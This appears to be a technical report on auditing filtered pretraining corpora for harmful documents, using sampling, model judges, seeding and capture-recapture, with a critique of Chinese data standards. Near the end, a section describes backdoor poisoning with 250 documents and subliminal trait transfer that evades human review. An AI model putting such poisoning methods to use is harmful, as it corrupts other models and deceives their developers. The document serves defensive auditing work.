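The first term is the rate according to the model, and the second subtracts the model's average error in the human sample. If the model flags 0.085% of a million documents, and in 10,000 others it flags nine where readers find eight harmful, the estimate is 0.085% − 0.01% = 0.075%. The standard error is

SE = √( Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N ).

Once N reaches a million, the second part is small, so labelling the whole pile would barely improve this estimate. The method beats human reading alone if the model's errors vary clearly less than the quantity it predicts, so that Var(f − y) is clearly smaller than Var(y).

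When harmful documents are rare, the condition is roughly that more than half of the model's flags are correct. Var(y) is then about equal to the share of documents that are harmful, and Var(f − y) to the share on which the model's label differs from the reader's. These differences are the model's misses plus its false alarms, while the harmful documents are its misses plus its correct flags. The differences are therefore fewer than the harmful documents only when the false alarms are fewer than the correct flags.

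At a residual-harm rate of 0.08%, a model that catches 90% of harmful documents meets that condition only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.07% of harmless ones. The table gives the relative standard error with 10,000 human readings, which is 35% without a model.

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Estimate above | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 88% | 17% | 16% |
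| 0.072% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 41% | 28% |
| 1% | 7% | 125% | 34% |

A model with a 1% false-alarm rate makes the estimate useless. It might flag 1.07% of a million documents and, by chance, 1.17% of the 10,000 that people read. If readers find eight harmful documents, the estimate is 1.07% − 1.17% + 0.08% = −0.02%.

The last column uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the model's labels by a weight so the auditor can discount a poor model. With the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to the model's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are right. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that the *PPI++* guarantee of always improving on intervals from human labels alone holds only for large samples. The auditor has to learn the weight from the same scarce human labels, and the harm from errors in the weight can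 exceed the benefit of the model's labels. In one experiment in that paper with 20 human labels, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 87% of the time.

How well an auditor can learn the weight from 10,000 labels depends on how many of the labeled documents are harmful. Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for a version that learns the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other. For rare harm, the formula implies that the method does worse than human reading alone if the sample contains, on average, fewer than two harmful documents that the model also flags. At the tolerable rate of 0.02% and a sensitivity of 90%, a sample of 10,000 contains 1.8 such documents on average. At 0.08%, in the table's first row, learning the weight raises the relative error from 16% to about 28%. An auditor would do better to fix the weight beforehand, using a test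 set.

A model that is far too inaccurate to count harmful documents can still be very useful for choosing which documents people read. A model that catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 1.07% of the retained pile. About 7% of the flagged documents would be harmful, making them almost the same as the top stratum in the first example. Stratified sampling with those flags reduces the relative error to about 14%, compared with 34% at best from correcting the model's labels.

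The two uses can be combined. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) correct the model's labels separately in each stratum, which helps when the model is more reliable on some kinds of document than others. But this correction adds little when the strata are based on the model's scores. Liu and colleagues found that after dividing their data into ten score bands, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

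Active methods choose individual items for human reading, usually those the model is least sure about. On question-answering data, Liu and colleagues found that one such method beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of 19 systems, but beat simple proportional strata for only four. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports a newer method that reached a target precision with 616 human labels, while the next best needed 742. That test used news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated rates from 10% to 90%. Savings at those rates are weak evidence of what to expect in a corpus where one document in 1,200 is harmful, and choosing the documents a model is unsure about makes people less likely to find those it confidently misjudges.

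None of these methods removes the uncertainty about how many harmful documents received low scores. If readers check 10,000 random documents and find no harmful one that the model missed, such documents could still make up 0.03% of the pile, the same limit as without a model.

### How accurately models judge harmful documents

In direct comparisons, good models perform close to a single trained reviewer but make different kinds of errors. Dobi and colleagues tested several models on posts that specialists had labelled under two policies. The table shows each model's difference, in percentage points, from one trained but non-expert human reviewer.

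| Reviewer | Policy A: share caught | Policy A: false alarms | Policy B: share caught | Policy B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model reviews | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Newer models have replaced all three and are probably better. But differences of several percentage points in the false-alarm rate matter a lot when the tolerable rate is below 0.1%. Ordinary web pages are much easier to classify than these test posts, so a model's false-alarm rate on a corpus should be far lower. An auditor can check this easily by running the model on random retained documents, because a model that flags 0.3% of them can't be wrongly flagging more than 0.3%.

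Older and smaller models do much worse. With GPT-4o, the prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote for web pages caught 79% of the harmful pages in their expert-labelled set, but only 57% of those with ideological harm, such as health disinformation. The same prompt caught 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and 3% with a small version of DeepSeek's R1, so an auditor who changes the model has to test the prompt again. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two models built for moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. They raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged a third of harmless items on average. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), people were more accurate overall than every model tested at identifying videos unsuitable for advertisers.

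The model must also apply the audit's definition of harm. Stranisci and colleagues ran three moderation models on 257,210 sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, and each classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. But the most frequent categories for one model, Qwen3Guard, included non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics, which the filters never tried to remove. An auditor who used such a model unchanged would mostly measure the difference between the model's rules and the filters' rules.

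### When the filter and the judge miss the same documents

Every figure above for a judge, a model that labels documents for an audit, comes from a test set. Harm is harder to recognise in the documents the filter kept, because the filter has already removed the most obvious cases. The important figure for an audit is the share of harmful documents the filter missed that the judge catches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula needed. If the filter misses a share m₁ of harmful documents, the judge misses a share m₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

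m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁)) · √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

Take a filter that misses 2% and a judge that misses 10%:

| Correlation between their misses | Share of the filter's misses that the judge catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.43 (the highest possible) | 0% |

A modest correlation is enough to make the judge unreliable for auditing. At a correlation of 0.25, someone who corrected the judge's count for a sensitivity of 90% would report less than half of the remaining harm. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of open-weight models. Those models were judging whether simple claims were true, so the correlation for harmful documents could be higher or lower.

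Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much. Using one method of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so using better models won't necessarily remove the problem.

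Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The test included deliberately ambiguous items as well as easy ones, so the overlap may be smaller for clear cases of harm. Even so, unanimous approval from a panel is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

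Shared blind spots often come from the way people build the filter. Mendu and colleagues used their GPT-4o prompt to label the training data for a smaller classifier, then tested that classifier on labels from the same prompt. The classifier caught 81% of the pages that the prompt had labelled harmful. A harmful page that the prompt had labelled harmless counted as harmless in both training and testing, so the test could not reveal it as a miss. In the example corpus, Llama 3.3 70B extracted the keywords for O'Brien and colleagues' filter and labelled the web pages the team used to check it. If an auditor also used Llama to judge the retained documents, the filter, its test and its audit would all depend on the same model's judgement of what counts as dangerous biology.

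Dvořák, Bím and colleagues met the same difficulty when they searched 4 million scanned library pages for sheet music (*DEMUN*, 2026). A classifier flagged about 100,000 pages, and people who checked them found 1,507 with music. To estimate what share the classifier had missed, the team retrained it and found that the new versions missed 1% to 2% of the known music pages. They acknowledge that this is only a lower bound, since it can't include pages that every version misses. If they had read 3,000 random unflagged pages and found no music, they could have put an upper limit of about 3,900 on the number of missed pages. That is more than twice the number they found, but the limit would have held for every kind of page.

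Before using a judge, an auditor can run it on the roughly 190 harmful test documents that the keyword list missed. If it catches 90% of all harmful test documents but only 40% of these, the auditor should use the 40% figure. Gorbett and colleagues offer another check, which needs no human labels: each model judges both a claim and its opposite. If two models each accept both statements, they have certainly made a shared error. However, a model can pass this check while being wrong, for example by calling a dangerous page harmless and denying that it is harmful.

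### How much human reading models can replace

There are serious arguments for replacing most human readers with models. Dobi and colleagues report that models at Pinterest label more than a million posts a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, labeling a million average documents from the example corpus would cost about $1,200, compared with about $1.6 million for people paid $25 an hour to read them in full. A model that receives each document separately doesn't get bored, and its labels don't drift as harmful documents become rare. Using models also spares people distressing text and reduces the number who must see hazardous biology. Human readers are a weak standard anyway, since they may miss 30% of rare harmful documents, perhaps including many of the same ones the filter missed.

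These arguments are convincing for common offensive text, where the limits are loose and a few thousand human labels are enough to measure a model's errors, but they are much less convincing for specialist knowledge. If a judge passes a million documents, that can show that the kinds of harm it recognises are extremely rare. But only people can determine how much of the remaining harm is of those kinds, by reading random documents that the judge passed. When harm is rare, this takes nearly as many readings as an audit without a judge. Until auditors have measured how much judges' misses overlap with filters' misses on real corpora, a developer who replaces the random human sample with a judge is relying on the untested assumption that the two miss documents independently.

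A model can still reduce the human reading by serving as a second reader. The plan for specialist knowledge needs about 13,150 documents if readers catch 70% of the harm. If a model then checks the same documents and catches 60% of what the readers missed, together they catch 88%, and the audit needs only about 10,450 documents, which saves 170 hours of full reading. A 1% false-alarm rate would send about 105 harmless documents to a specialist, who would need 17 hours to clear them. If the model misses so much of the same harm as the readers that it catches only 20% of their misses, the saving is still about 65 hours. As with the filter's scores, readers should not see the model's label before giving their own.

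## Finding harms too rare for a random sample

LAION-5B is a list of links to captioned images on the web, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, counts more than 5.85 billion entries. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

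If 3,226 was the full number, one entry in 1.8 million was illegal. Someone drawing entries at random would have needed about 5.4 million draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 17.4 million if only the confirmed instances were illegal. Finding one would have shown that the list contained such images, but not how many. The law also doesn't allow researchers to search for such images themselves, as Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

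Thiel had software do it instead. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, reduces an image to a fingerprint that survives small changes and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. By default it accepts about five queries a second, so checking every link would have taken 37 years. The links in the outside tip that prompted the project produced no matches. Thiel then checked the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and the scores LAION's software had given them for explicit content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked the matches. Thiel also looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones, ran a classifier on images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, and compared exact fingerprints with a US database of known images.

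His count is a minimum. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and he guesses that the true number was two to five times what he found. LAION (2024) compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million exact fingerprints from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, but calls that number an upper bound because many of the links had probably died by then. That is a reasonable limit on how many known images people could still download in 2024, but developers may have trained on more illegal images than that, because exact fingerprints can't match images that none of the organisations had recorded or resized copies of those they had.

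### Testing every document by machine

Software can search a whole corpus for any defect it can test for exactly. For example, it can confirm that credentials work, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services, by trying to log in with them. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how the company Truffle Security tried this on every public dataset on Hugging Face. In 187 million files, the company found 221,303 different working credentials, spread over 6,003 datasets.

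An earlier scan by the same company found 11,908 working credentials in 2.67 billion web pages (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*). Many appeared repeatedly, one of them 57,029 times, so 2.76 million pages contained at least one credential. Those pages make up about one in 970, so a random sample of 2,900 pages would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But 37% of the credentials, about 4,400, each appeared on only one page. The chance that a randomly drawn page contains any particular one of these is one in 2.67 billion.

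A full scan has no sampling error, but it covers only what the scanner can read and recognise. Once Truffle Security's software could scan another kind of storage on Hugging Face, the company found what Ayrey calls a vast quantity of new keys. A scan's results also depend on what it counts. Leon counted only credentials that worked, although strings that merely looked like credentials were far more common and can also teach a model to write passwords into code.

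An auditor should run such a scan for everything that has an exact test, not only for known illegal files. Thiel thinks LAION could have kept out every known abuse image by checking fingerprints while it built the dataset. LAION instead relied on its own software and a list of keywords, which included terms like "underaged" that people who share such images don't use.

### Seeding the filter

No exact test exists for dangerous biology, but an auditor can run documents that experts already know to be harmful through the filter and count how many it discards. This is called seeding, and it tests the filter as control documents test the readers. If the filter discards all 300 seeds, then by the rule of three, its recall for documents of that kind is above 99%, with 95% confidence.

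Showing the same thing by reading retained documents takes much longer, especially when harm is rare. The table gives the number of random retained documents that readers who make no mistakes would have to check, finding none harmful, to show that the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues missed at most 1% of the harmful documents.

| Harmful share of the original corpus | Harmful documents | Readings with nothing found | Seeds, all caught |
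|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 million | 27,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 410,000 | 274,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 41,000 | 2.7 million | 300 |

The number of seeds stays the same because the test doesn't depend on how common harm is in the corpus. For the same reason, the test can't give a residual-harm rate without a separate estimate of how much harm there was before filtering.

The main weakness of seeding is that its result holds only for documents like the seeds. Experts asked for examples of dangerous biology will probably think of research papers, as the people who built the filter did. Suppose half of the harmful documents in a corpus are papers, of which the filter catches 99%, and half are forum posts, of which it catches 60%. An auditor who seeds only with papers will report 99% recall, but the filter's overall recall is about 80%. The test set of O'Brien and colleagues works like a large seeding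 test, but nearly all its seeds are papers or rewritten papers, so it can't measure how many forum posts the keyword list would miss.

Each kind of document therefore needs its own seeds. If 300 seeds are divided equally among ten kinds, catching all of them shows only that recall is above 90% for each kind. If the filter misses three of the 300, the best estimate of its overall recall is 99%, but the true figure could be as low as 97.4%.

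The seeds must be new to the filter. A published paper may already be among the classifier's training examples or the texts that supplied the keywords, so the auditor should compare the seeds with both. People who haven't seen the keyword list should choose the seeds. The seeds should also enter at the start of processing, as web pages or PDFs, because text extraction may garble a technical term and the keyword list will then fail to match it. The auditor should run the test on a copy of the corpus so that the seeds the filter misses don't end up in the training data.

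### Estimating what two detectors missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items a search missed. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count the fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later catches more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

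For a corpus, two detectors search the retained pile, and people confirm which of the flagged documents are harmful. Write n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of harmful documents that each detector found, and m for the number that both found. If the detectors work independently, the second finds the same share of the first one's documents as of all the harmful documents, so m/n₁ = n₂/N, and the total N is n₁n₂/m. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small counts:

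N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Suppose the first detector finds 400 harmful documents and the second 300, with 200 in common. Then N = 401 × 301 / 201 − 1, or about 600. The two detectors together found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different documents, so they missed about 100. The usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 566 to 633, which puts the number missed between 66 and 133.

That interval allows for chance but not for detectors that miss the same documents. Suppose the pile contains 1,000 harmful documents, and 400 of them use none of the vocabulary either detector recognises. Of the other 600, the first detector finds two thirds and the second finds half, independently. The counts are again 400, 300 and 200, and the formula again gives 600. The auditor would report about 100 missed documents when there are 500, and could not detect the mistake from the counts.

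Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated how many AI agent actions were missing from every log in a system where the true number was known. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. Estimates from those two logs alone were on average 54 actions too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the system's state after the agents had acted, the intervals contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

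An auditor should therefore choose detectors that work in different ways. A classifier that reads the text and a search for pages that link to known dangerous papers would be a better pair than two language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. But if one detector finds mostly papers and the other mostly forum posts, they will have few documents in common, and the estimate will be too high.

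False alarms also make the estimate too high, so people must confirm the finds first. If 100 of the first detector's 400 documents were actually harmless, the true counts would be 300, 300 and 200, and the total would be 450 instead of 600. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) states that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. It also describes how Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection by treating the flaws that each inspector found as a catch. They tried it on 13 reviews but couldn't check the estimates, because nobody knew how many flaws there really were, just as an auditor doesn't know how many harmful documents a corpus contains.

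LAION's clean-up shows how hard a real case is to interpret. Thiel's fingerprints matched 1,714 links, C3P's matched 1,129 and the IWF's matched 18, for a total of 2,236 different links. The two large lists must therefore have shared between 607 and 625 links, and Chapman's formula gives a total of 3,100 to 3,200, some 900 more than LAION removed. But Thiel had relied on C3P to check his matches, so the lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. LAION also didn't look at the images, so some matches may be false, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate is good evidence that 2,236 was not the full number, but the full number remains uncertain.

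### Searching outward from known misses

A filter that misses one document often misses similar ones for the same reason. For one part of LAION-5B, Thiel began with 27 images that PhotoDNA had matched and retrieved the entries most similar to each. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, this gave 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. This rate, one in 22, is about 80,000 times the rate in the whole dataset. Many of the 88 matches were copies, and only 43 different images were among them.

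OpenAI used the same idea in 2022 to improve the filters that removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions collected to train its image generator, DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff first labelled images that the classifier had flagged. This reduced false alarms but couldn't reveal the harmful images that the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each without some of the labelled examples, and noted which harmful images the versions tended to miss when they hadn't trained on them. It then searched the unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of those misses and had people label those neighbours. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful images it found this way.

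The method also works for text. A language model can convert each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents on similar subjects get similar numbers. In the example corpus, an auditor could start from the roughly 190 harmful test documents that the keyword list missed and retrieve the 20 nearest retained documents to each. Reading all 3,800 in full would take about 240 hours. If one in 22 were harmful, as in Thiel's search, readers would find about 170, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size at a residual-harm rate of 0.08%. Nobody knows whether the search would work as well for text as for images, but even a tenth of that yield would be worth the time. The developer can add the harmful documents to the classifier's training examples and use them to start another search.

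One confirmed harmful document proves that the filter let something through, which is enough to fail the corpus if the limit for that material is zero. A search that finds nothing doesn't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find it. For example, the links that came with the tip to Stanford produced no matches, yet the dataset contained at least a thousand abuse images.

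A search that finds no new harmful documents is more informative if the auditor has planted known ones for it to find. Suppose the auditor secretly adds 50 known harmful documents to a copy of the retained pile, and the search finds 45 of them and nothing else. A search that finds 90% of such documents would miss both of two others like them only about 1% of the time, if it misses them independently. This guarantee is far stricter than random reading could give, but it applies only to documents like the 50.

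### Elusion tests in court cases

Reading random documents from the retained pile is the corpus version of the elusion test that lawyers use in technology-assisted review (TAR), where software sorts the documents. Elusion tests are appealing partly because measuring recall from a sample of the whole collection takes too much reading when relevant documents are rare, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*.

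The tests have well-known weaknesses. One is the habit of reading 2,399 documents regardless of the case, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates the share of relevant documents left behind to within two percentage points, which is of little use if the share that matters is a tenth of a percentage point. If readers found nothing harmful in 2,399 documents from the example corpus, up to 469,000 harmful documents could remain. Another weakness is retraining the software and retesting until a sample passes, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes as common. Repeated testing makes a pass by chance more likely.

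The most serious weakness is that the test can miss relevant documents outside the set it samples. ACEDS gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers read one million, marking 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and the software set aside the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But when experts also sample the documents the reviewers read, they find that only 225,000 of those marked relevant really were, and that the reviewers wrongly rejected another 300,000. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

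Real cases show similar gaps. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test estimated recall at 100%, but an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the software had sorted it, found 64%. The elusion test was correct about the documents the software had set aside, but it missed relevant documents that human reviewers had marked irrelevant. In two large cases, about Uber and insulin prices, US courts refused to accept an elusion test as the only check.

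An auditor of O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter would make the same mistake by sampling only the documents that the keyword list cleared. The audit would miss every harmful document that the classifier released. Everything the classifier released contains at least two listed terms, so these documents are among the most likely to contain dangerous biology. The audit would also miss any harmful documents that staff restored by hand after a complaint about over-removal. The auditor has to sample from everything the model trains on, however each document got into the corpus.

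### Documents disguised as harmless

All of these methods depend on someone or something recognising a harmful document, and an attacker can write documents that nobody would recognise as harmful. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and such documents need not contain any dangerous information. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that never mentions the trait, is more troubling.

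*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with paraphrases written by a model that preferred a particular animal. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A keyword analysis, a second judge, and strict checks that the paraphrases kept the original meaning did not explain the effect away.

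Careful reading is useless against such text. If readers' sensitivity to it is zero, judging any number of documents clean puts no upper limit on how common it is. Seeding and similarity search don't help much either, since both start from harmful documents that someone has already identified.

The danger to a web corpus is still uncertain. Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of copies of the same model. Results for different models are mixed, and a liking for dolphins is harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of training task, but its strength varied a lot. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. The training data in those experiments came from the model with the preference, whereas in a pretraining corpus such text would be mixed with hundreds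 of millions of other documents, which would probably weaken the effect.

Software may eventually detect what readers can't, but an auditor shouldn't yet count on either of these two approaches. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and blocked the hidden transfer without making the model worse at its task. Data attribution instead tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the training documents that caused it, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably.

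Checking where documents came from is more promising. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each synthetic document and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A developer can do this for text that it generated or bought, but not for web pages, because nobody knows which of them a model wrote. The developer can at least make sure that nobody replaces a document after the audit. In early 2023, LAION computed fingerprints of its images so that an attacker who took over a web address couldn't substitute a new image. A year later, it used the same fingerprints to find the abuse images.

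## Judging the checks and rules that already exist

China's national standards for generative AI specify how many training documents people should read and what share may be harmful, so they are unusually easy to judge as sampling plans. Two have been in force since November 2025. GB/T 45654 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) covers AI services for the public, and GB/T 45652 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data*, 2025) covers the training data.

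GB/T 45654 requires people to check at least 4,000 random items from each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks. Software must also check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The risks include terrorism, pornography, age discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and harm to the national image.

### A sharp test of a high limit

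The 4,000 items come from the data that will train the model, so the check tests the retained pile. It passes if no more than 4% of the items are harmful, which makes it a sampling plan with n = 4,000 and c = 160. The table gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, with counts for the 375.4 million retained documents of the example corpus.

| True harmful share | Harmful documents | Chance of passing |
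|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 million | practically 100% |
| 3% | 11.3 million | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 13.1 million | 96% |
| 4% | 15.0 million | 52% |
| 4.5% | 16.9 million | 7% |
| 5% | 18.8 million | 0.2% |

The plan separates good piles from bad ones well, because a pile at 3.5% nearly always passes and one at 4.55% fails 95% of the time. But its limit is well above the candidate rejectable rates for the retained pile, which were 1% for offensive text and 0.1% for specialist dangerous knowledge. A pile at either rate is almost certain to pass.

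The example corpus could probably pass without a filter, so passing is very weak evidence that the filter works. If 44% of what the strong filter discarded was harmful, then about 3.8% of the original documents were harmful, and the unfiltered corpus would pass 76% of the time. If only 11.4% of the discarded text was harmful, the original share was just under 1%, and the unfiltered corpus would always pass.

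This comparison assumes that dangerous biology counts as a listed risk, which is doubtful. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the standard's predecessor, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), which tells developers to watch for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But neither its list of risks nor the current standard's has a specific entry for knowledge of how to make them.

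A single verdict on 31 risks also hides rare ones. If 0.5% of a pile promoted terrorism, or 1.9 million documents, and another 2% contained other listed risks, the pile would still pass every time. Readers could learn much more from the same 4,000 documents by recording the category of each item they flag. If none of the 4,000 falls into a category, the rule of three limits that category to 0.075% of the pile, or about 280,000 documents. For the limits to hold for all 31 categories at once with 95% confidence, each must rise to 0.16%, or about 600,000 documents. That is still too many for the worst harms, but it is 25 times stricter than the overall limit.

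### What counts as a harmful item

The chance of passing falls steeply around 4%, so small differences in judgment decide the result. If one team of readers flags 3.5% of a pile and a stricter team flags 4.5%, the pile's chance of passing drops from 96% to 7%. Readers can easily disagree about listed risks such as harm to the national image or a breach of business ethics. Developers following GB/T 45654 must write procedures for recognising all 31 risks in a model's answers, but the standard has no equivalent instruction for reading training data.

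When readers miss harmful documents, a pile can pass with a larger share of harm than the stated limit. If readers caught 70% of harmful documents and raised no false alarms, they would flag 3.5% of a pile that is 5% harmful, and the pile would pass 96% of the time. The standard requires training and tests for the people who label data, which should help if the same people do the spot checks. It doesn't require control documents, so a developer can pass without knowing how often its readers miss harm.

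The standard also doesn't define "item". Suppose 6% of the documents in a pile each contain one harmful passage, and each document has six passages of equal length. The pile is almost certain to fail if auditors count documents, but certain to pass if they count passages, because only 1% of the passages are harmful. A developer can therefore meet the limit without removing anything, by splitting long documents before sampling.

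GB/T 45652 repeats the check of 4,000 items with a 96% limit, but draws one sample from all the training data instead of a separate sample for each data type. If 99% of the items are images, the sample contains about 40 texts. Even if 30% of those texts were harmful, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful items. For a mixed corpus, sampling each type separately is clearly better.

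### A machine check that a filter can pass automatically

Ten percent of the example's retained pile is 37.5 million documents. When software flags 2% of a sample that large, the margin of error is about 0.004 percentage points. Sampling error is negligible, so the result depends almost entirely on the classifier. If 6% of the documents in a pile are harmful but the classifier catches only a quarter of them and raises no false alarms, it flags 1.5% and the pile passes.

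A classifier can also fail a corpus that deserves to pass. The one Minder and colleagues used rated 4.7% of their documents as harmful, so their corpus would have failed a 98% check. But when Claude Opus 4.6 re-labelled samples of the flagged documents, it lowered the scores of 85% of those rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4, and it rated most of those scored 5 as benign. If the samples were typical, the flagged documents that Claude also considered harmful made up about 0.5% to 1.8% of the corpus, which is too few to fail the check.

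The limits of 4% for people and 2% for software can, oddly, be easier to meet with a worse classifier. A developer with a perfect classifier has to reduce the harmful share to 2%, while one whose classifier misses half of the harm and raises no false alarms can stop near 4%.

An even easier way to pass is to use the filter's own classifier for the check. The classifier has already removed everything it would flag, so it will flag nothing, however much harmful text remains. TC260's instructions don't prevent this. They required only that the keyword list and classifier cover enough of the listed risks, which the filter's own tools can do. The check would be far more informative if a different organisation supplied the classifier and measured its sensitivity on documents that the filter had missed.

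Neither standard includes a check on the discarded pile, although both encourage heavy filtering. GB/T 45654's guidance calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues has 6,178 terms on a single subject, and between 56% and 89% of what it discarded was probably harmless. GB/T 45654 does include a test for excessive caution in finished models, which may refuse no more than 5% of at least 300 questions that they should answer. But a model can pass that test and still answer poorly on a subject that the filter removed, because a poor answer doesn't count as a refusal.

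### Checks that allow nothing harmful

The standards also contain checks with an acceptance number of zero. The table compares them with the main plan.

| Check | Items read | Defects allowed | Share at which 95% of piles pass | Share at which 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654, listed risks | 4,000 | 160 | 3.5% | 4.55% |
| GB/T 45654, personal information | 4,000 | 0 | 0.0013% | 0.075% |
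| GB/T 45652, harm after preprocessing (strict reading) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

For personal information, people read 4,000 items drawn from all the training data. No item may contain personal information unless the person consented or the law provides another ground for using it. On the consumer's side, this check is about 60 times stricter than the main one, for the same amount of reading. But developers can count on passing only if fewer than one item in 78,000 breaks the rule. Names and email addresses are common on web pages, and developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so a web corpus can pass only if readers accept some other legal ground for nearly every name they see. The American research group that translated the standard says it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely.

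Under GB/T 45652, assessors check the data after preprocessing, which includes filtering. They draw at least 1,000 items. Each item must either be free of illegal or unhealthy information or have a record showing that the developer found the problem and kept the item out of training. How strict the check is depends on when the developer may write that record.

If the record must exist before the assessors draw their sample, a single harmful item that the filter missed fails the corpus. A clean result then limits the harmful share to 0.3%, or 1.1 million of the documents retained in the example. But the standard's larger check, of 4,000, becomes almost pointless, since a corpus with 1% harmful items is certain to pass it and almost certain to fail the check of 1,000. If the developer may write the record after the assessors find the item, every corpus can pass, because the developer can delete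 the few harmful items in the sample and leave the millions outside it. A regulator could settle the question in one sentence, and should require the record to exist before sampling.

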